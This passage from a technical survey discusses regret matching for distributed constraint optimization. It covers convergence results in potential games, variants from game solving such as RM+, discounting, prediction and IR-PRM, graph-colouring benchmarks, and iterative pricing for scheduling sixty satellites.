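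On the path, the guarantee is an average cost of at most 3.5. A random colouring costs exactly that much on average and is itself a coarse correlated equilibrium. The guarantee therefore rules out endless thrashing, which costs 7 in every round, but random guessing satisfies it just as the optimum does.

Low regret does not mean that the search is near a local optimum either. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the search chooses a single number between 0 and 1. It cycles through 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, where the function's slopes are 2, −1, −2 and 1. Its regret is exactly zero, although it could improve noticeably from each of these points.

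*Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (2023) presents a version of regret matching and proves that it converges to the best pure equilibrium. In a DCOP, that equilibrium is the global optimum, so no such method can be fast on every problem unless NP-hard problems are easy to solve.

### From 2008 to 2021

In their 2008 colouring benchmarks, Chapman and colleagues found that regret matching reached 0.956 of the optimal reward with 0.05 messages per agent per cycle. Spatial adaptive play reached 0.992 but needed 1.32 messages. Only 2% of the regret matching runs ended at an optimum, and many did not reach an equilibrium within 80 cycles. Allowing only the agent with the most to gain in each neighbourhood to move did not help, and raised the number of messages to 3.97.

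Part of the reason may be how they turned regrets into probabilities. Their agents switched to another value with a probability equal to its average regret divided by a large constant, and otherwise kept their current value. With three colours and three neighbours, the constant is between 6 and 7, so an agent with an average regret of 1 for one other colour switches only about 15% of the time. The infrequent switching explains the small number of messages, and probably some of the slowness.

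*Neural Regret-Matching for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) looks at a different weakness. In its example, one agent chooses between T and F, and a second agent then replies. In the first round, T costs the first agent 1 and F would have cost 3. Regret is measured against the average cost of the agent's draw, which is 2, so T gets a regret of +1 and F gets −1. The agent never chooses F afterwards, although the optimal assignment combines F with a different reply from the second agent.

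To fix this, they round every small regret up to a positive number $\delta_t$, so that every value keeps some chance of being chosen. In the example, T and F would then be equally likely in round 2. They prove that the agents still have no regret in the long run if $\delta_t$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{t}$, and they set $\delta_t = t^{0.45}$ in their experiments.

Agents can also keep separate regrets for separate situations, called contexts. The agents form a tree and draw values from the root downwards, and each agent looks up the regrets it has recorded for the values chosen above it. The regrets it learned while its parent held F therefore do not affect its choice when the parent holds T. Afterwards, the agents pass their choices back up the tree and update their regrets.

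The drawback is memory, because a context that covers ten other agents with ten values each can take ten billion forms. Each agent therefore trains a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, to estimate the regrets. Deng and colleagues report that this method clearly beat the best existing ones on random, scale-free and sensor-network problems. But the agents must act in sequence along the tree and train their networks during the search.

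### Variants from game solving

In July 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues returned to agents that only exchange values with their neighbours each round, without a tree. They asked whether improvements to regret matching from programs that solve games such as poker would also help with DCOPs. The table lists three of the improved variants and, for each, the probability that agent 2 leaves its best reply after round 3 of the example above.

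| Variant | What changes | Agent 2 turns black |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regret matching | nothing | 33% |
| Flooring (RM+) | a regret that falls below 0 goes back to 0 | 33% |
| Discounting (DRM) | old regrets shrink every round before the new ones are added | 12% |
| Prediction (PRM) | the latest round counts twice when the agent calculates its probabilities | 0% |

Flooring makes no difference here because no regret has been negative yet, but it matters later. After 50 rounds in the trap, agent 2's plain regret for black would be −96. If agent 1 then turned white for some outside reason, black would save 4 per round, but agent 2 would need 25 rounds before it tried black. With flooring, it would turn black with probability one half after one round.

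For discounting, the table multiplies positive regrets by $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$, the factor Zilberstein and colleagues chose. This factor is 0.74 in round 2 and 0.999 in round 100, so it mostly helps agents forget the chaotic early rounds. Prediction assumes that the next round will resemble the last one. Discounting and prediction both make an agent respond more to present costs, so in this example they make it less likely to escape. That is unsurprising, since their developers wanted to reach equilibria faster.

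*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) introduces another variant, increasing-regret predictive regret matching (IR-PRM). IR-PRM treats an agent's regrets as a vector. The prediction can change the vector's direction but not its length, so the length never falls from round to round. The longer the vector, the less one new round can change the probabilities, so the agent settles down without anyone tuning a step size.

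Zilberstein and colleagues also tested multiplicative weights, which draws value $v$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta R(v)}$. This is the logit rule from simulated annealing, applied to total costs over all past rounds. After $t$ rounds, it is equivalent to using average past costs at a temperature of $1/(\eta t)$, so the temperature falls automatically.

### The theorem for potential games

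For about two decades, no one knew whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibria in potential games, the class that contains every DCOP game. In 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the floored version does, in a paper for ICLR 2026.

Their proof uses an agent's gap $g$, the expected saving from switching to its best value. They show that when the agent updates while the others keep their probabilities, its expected cost falls by at least $g^2/S$, where $S$ is the sum of its regrets after the update. If costs are scaled so that no agent's payoff varies by more than 1, and each agent has at most $m$ values, then $S$ is at most $m\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$.

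Suppose that in each of $T$ rounds some agent still has a gap above $\epsilon$. Each of these rounds lowers the expected total cost by at least $\epsilon^2/(m\sqrt{t})$, and the sum of these reductions cannot exceed the difference $\rho$ between the highest and lowest total cost. Hence

$$\rho \ \ge\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\epsilon^2}{m\sqrt{t}} \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{T}}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \le \frac{(m\rho)^2}{\epsilon^4}$$

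On the four-agent path, dividing all costs by 4 gives $\rho = 1.75$. The bound for $\epsilon = 0.1$ is then about 122,500 rounds, although the problem has only 16 assignments. If the agents shrink all their regrets by 10% every round, a second bound in the paper gives about 1,100 rounds.

These bounds assume that agents update one after another. If agents update simultaneously, the general bound grows with $1/\epsilon^8$ instead of $1/\epsilon^4$, unless they start with suitably large regrets. The proofs also assume that each agent knows its expected costs, given its neighbours' probabilities. DCOP agents draw values and see only what their neighbours drew, a case that Anagnostides and colleagues leave to future work. Agents could compute their expected costs if they sent each other probabilities instead of a value, but each message would then contain one probability for every value the sender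 can take.

Even then, the equilibrium may be mixed, with agents continuing to choose at random. If the path agents all start with equal probabilities for black and white, both colours have the same expected cost for every agent, so all regrets stay at 0 and the probabilities never change. The agents are at an exact Nash equilibrium from the first round, with an average cost of 3.5.

Without flooring, regret matching can be extremely slow. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player games with identical payoffs, which amount to a DCOP with a single constraint. The players move through a series of slightly better combinations, and while they play one, their regrets for the later ones become more and more negative. Each move to the next combination therefore takes many times longer than the one before. With 11 values per player, reaching a reasonable approximation of an equilibrium takes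 at least 638 million rounds, although either player could find the best combination by checking 121 table entries.

The theorem does not cover IR-PRM either. Its strongest results are for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas DCOP agents share their costs. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that IR-PRM with flooring converges to a single equilibrium in these games if the players take turns. For a related algorithm, they also found a game in which players converge if they take turns but not if they update together. Zilberstein and colleagues, whose agents update together, describe their method as a heuristic search.

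### Colouring results

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the regret methods with DSA-C, MGM-2, GDBA and a version of Max-sum on 60 three-colouring problems with 10 to 100 agents, half on random networks and half on scale-free ones. Each algorithm ran ten times per problem, for up to 30 seconds, with settings tuned on 50 other problems.

The regret methods matched or beat every other algorithm except DSA. Flooring, discounting, IR-PRM with flooring and multiplicative weights gave similar results. DSA-C is also simpler because its agents store no regrets, so these experiments give no reason to replace it on colouring problems. The comparison omitted DSA-SDP, DPSA and DGLS, which all did well in the experiments described in earlier sections.

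### Scheduling sixty satellites

The satellite problem gave a very different result. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated six hours in which 60 satellites had to photograph cities chosen from 634 of the world's most populous. Each satellite can take only one picture at a time, needs time to turn its sensor, and has limited memory, which it empties when it passes over one of two ground stations. The score is the share of requests the satellites fulfil.

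Writing all this as one DCOP would take an enormous number of variables, so they split the problem in two. They use a DCOP to assign each request to a satellite, ignoring the scheduling constraints. Each satellite then uses an exact solver to schedule as many of its assigned requests as it can.

Iterative pricing passes information between the two levels. Every request is worth 1 at first. If a satellite receives a request and cannot fit it in, the value of giving that request to that satellite falls by a step size $\alpha$, and the DCOP agents choose again. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the value falls to 0.9, so giving the request to another satellite that can see the city becomes slightly better. With $\alpha = 15$, the best setting for the strongest regret method, it falls to −14, and leaving the request unassigned is better than trying the same satellite again. This pricing resembles a breakout,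 because it penalises the particular combination that failed. The satellite's own solver also gives a request more weight after each failure.

Constraint generation, the alternative tested, forbids the exact set of requests that a satellite could not fit in. The agents learn little from this, because removing one request often leaves a set that still does not fit.

They ran each of the 20 problems 20 times. The table also includes neighbourhood stochastic search (NSS), an earlier method that divides the satellites and requests into small subproblems and runs DSA on them.

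| Method | Requests fulfilled | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 87.0% | 84,180 |
| Constraint generation with MGM-2 | 86.7% | 696,087 |
| Iterative pricing with context-based IR-PRM | 99.2% | 1,331,750 |

Most of the gain came from combining pricing with regret learning, since neither achieved much without the other. Under constraint generation, MGM-2 scored highest, at 86.7%, ahead of the regret methods. Under pricing, MGM-2 improved but stayed below 90%. DSA-C and Max-sum also stayed below 90%, and pricing did not clearly help them. The regret methods all exceeded 90% under pricing, and the best one beat every conventional solver by more than nine percentage points.

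Zilberstein and colleagues don't establish why regret learning and pricing work so well together. Step size may have played some part. They report each algorithm at the best step size they found, and the regret methods had more to gain from this because they were much more sensitive to step size than DSA-C, MGM-2 or Max-sum.

The best regret methods also used contexts, the current values of an agent's neighbours. This seems natural for assigning requests, since taking a request is useful only if no other satellite has it, and a single regret would average over both cases. But contexts made the results worse under constraint generation, and this reasoning does not explain why.

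The extra quality requires about 16 times as many messages as NSS. This matters in orbit because heavy communication there is unreliable and may cost money, as Zilberstein and Chien (2026) point out in *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations*. They also assume that a satellite knows which other satellites exist but not which of them share its constraints, whereas most DCOP algorithms rely on agents knowing their neighbours. Zilberstein and colleagues hope to use their methods in NASA's FAME mission, with flight tests in 2027.

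### Damping and inertia

Many DCOP algorithms need a way to stop agents from changing too often. Zilberstein and colleagues tried two such methods with regret matching. Damping mixes an agent's new probabilities with its old ones. Inertia makes an agent keep its current value with a fixed probability $p_I$ and draw a new one otherwise, much as a DSA agent moves only with probability $p$. In their colouring tests, regret matching did best with neither.

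They also prove that inertia can destroy the no-regret property. Their example has one agent, two values and an opponent who sets the payoffs after seeing the agent's last choice. Repeating that choice earns −1 and switching earns +1. An agent that keeps its value with probability $p_I$ and otherwise switches earns $1 - 2p_I$ per round on average. The payoffs of the two values always sum to zero, so over $T$ rounds the better fixed value earns at least 0. The expected regret after the first round is therefore at least

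$$(2p_I - 1)(T - 1)$$

For $p_I = 0.7$ and 1,000 rounds this is about 400, and it keeps growing at the same rate. The argument proves nothing when $p_I$ is one half or less.

This probably does not explain the experimental result, because neighbours in a DCOP do not behave like this opponent. In graph colouring, a neighbour that replies to an agent's last colour picks a different one, so the agent does better by repeating its colour. Regret matching may not need inertia. The agents on the path stopped swapping colours after two rounds because their regrets for the two colours had become equal, so adding inertia would only have slowed the search.
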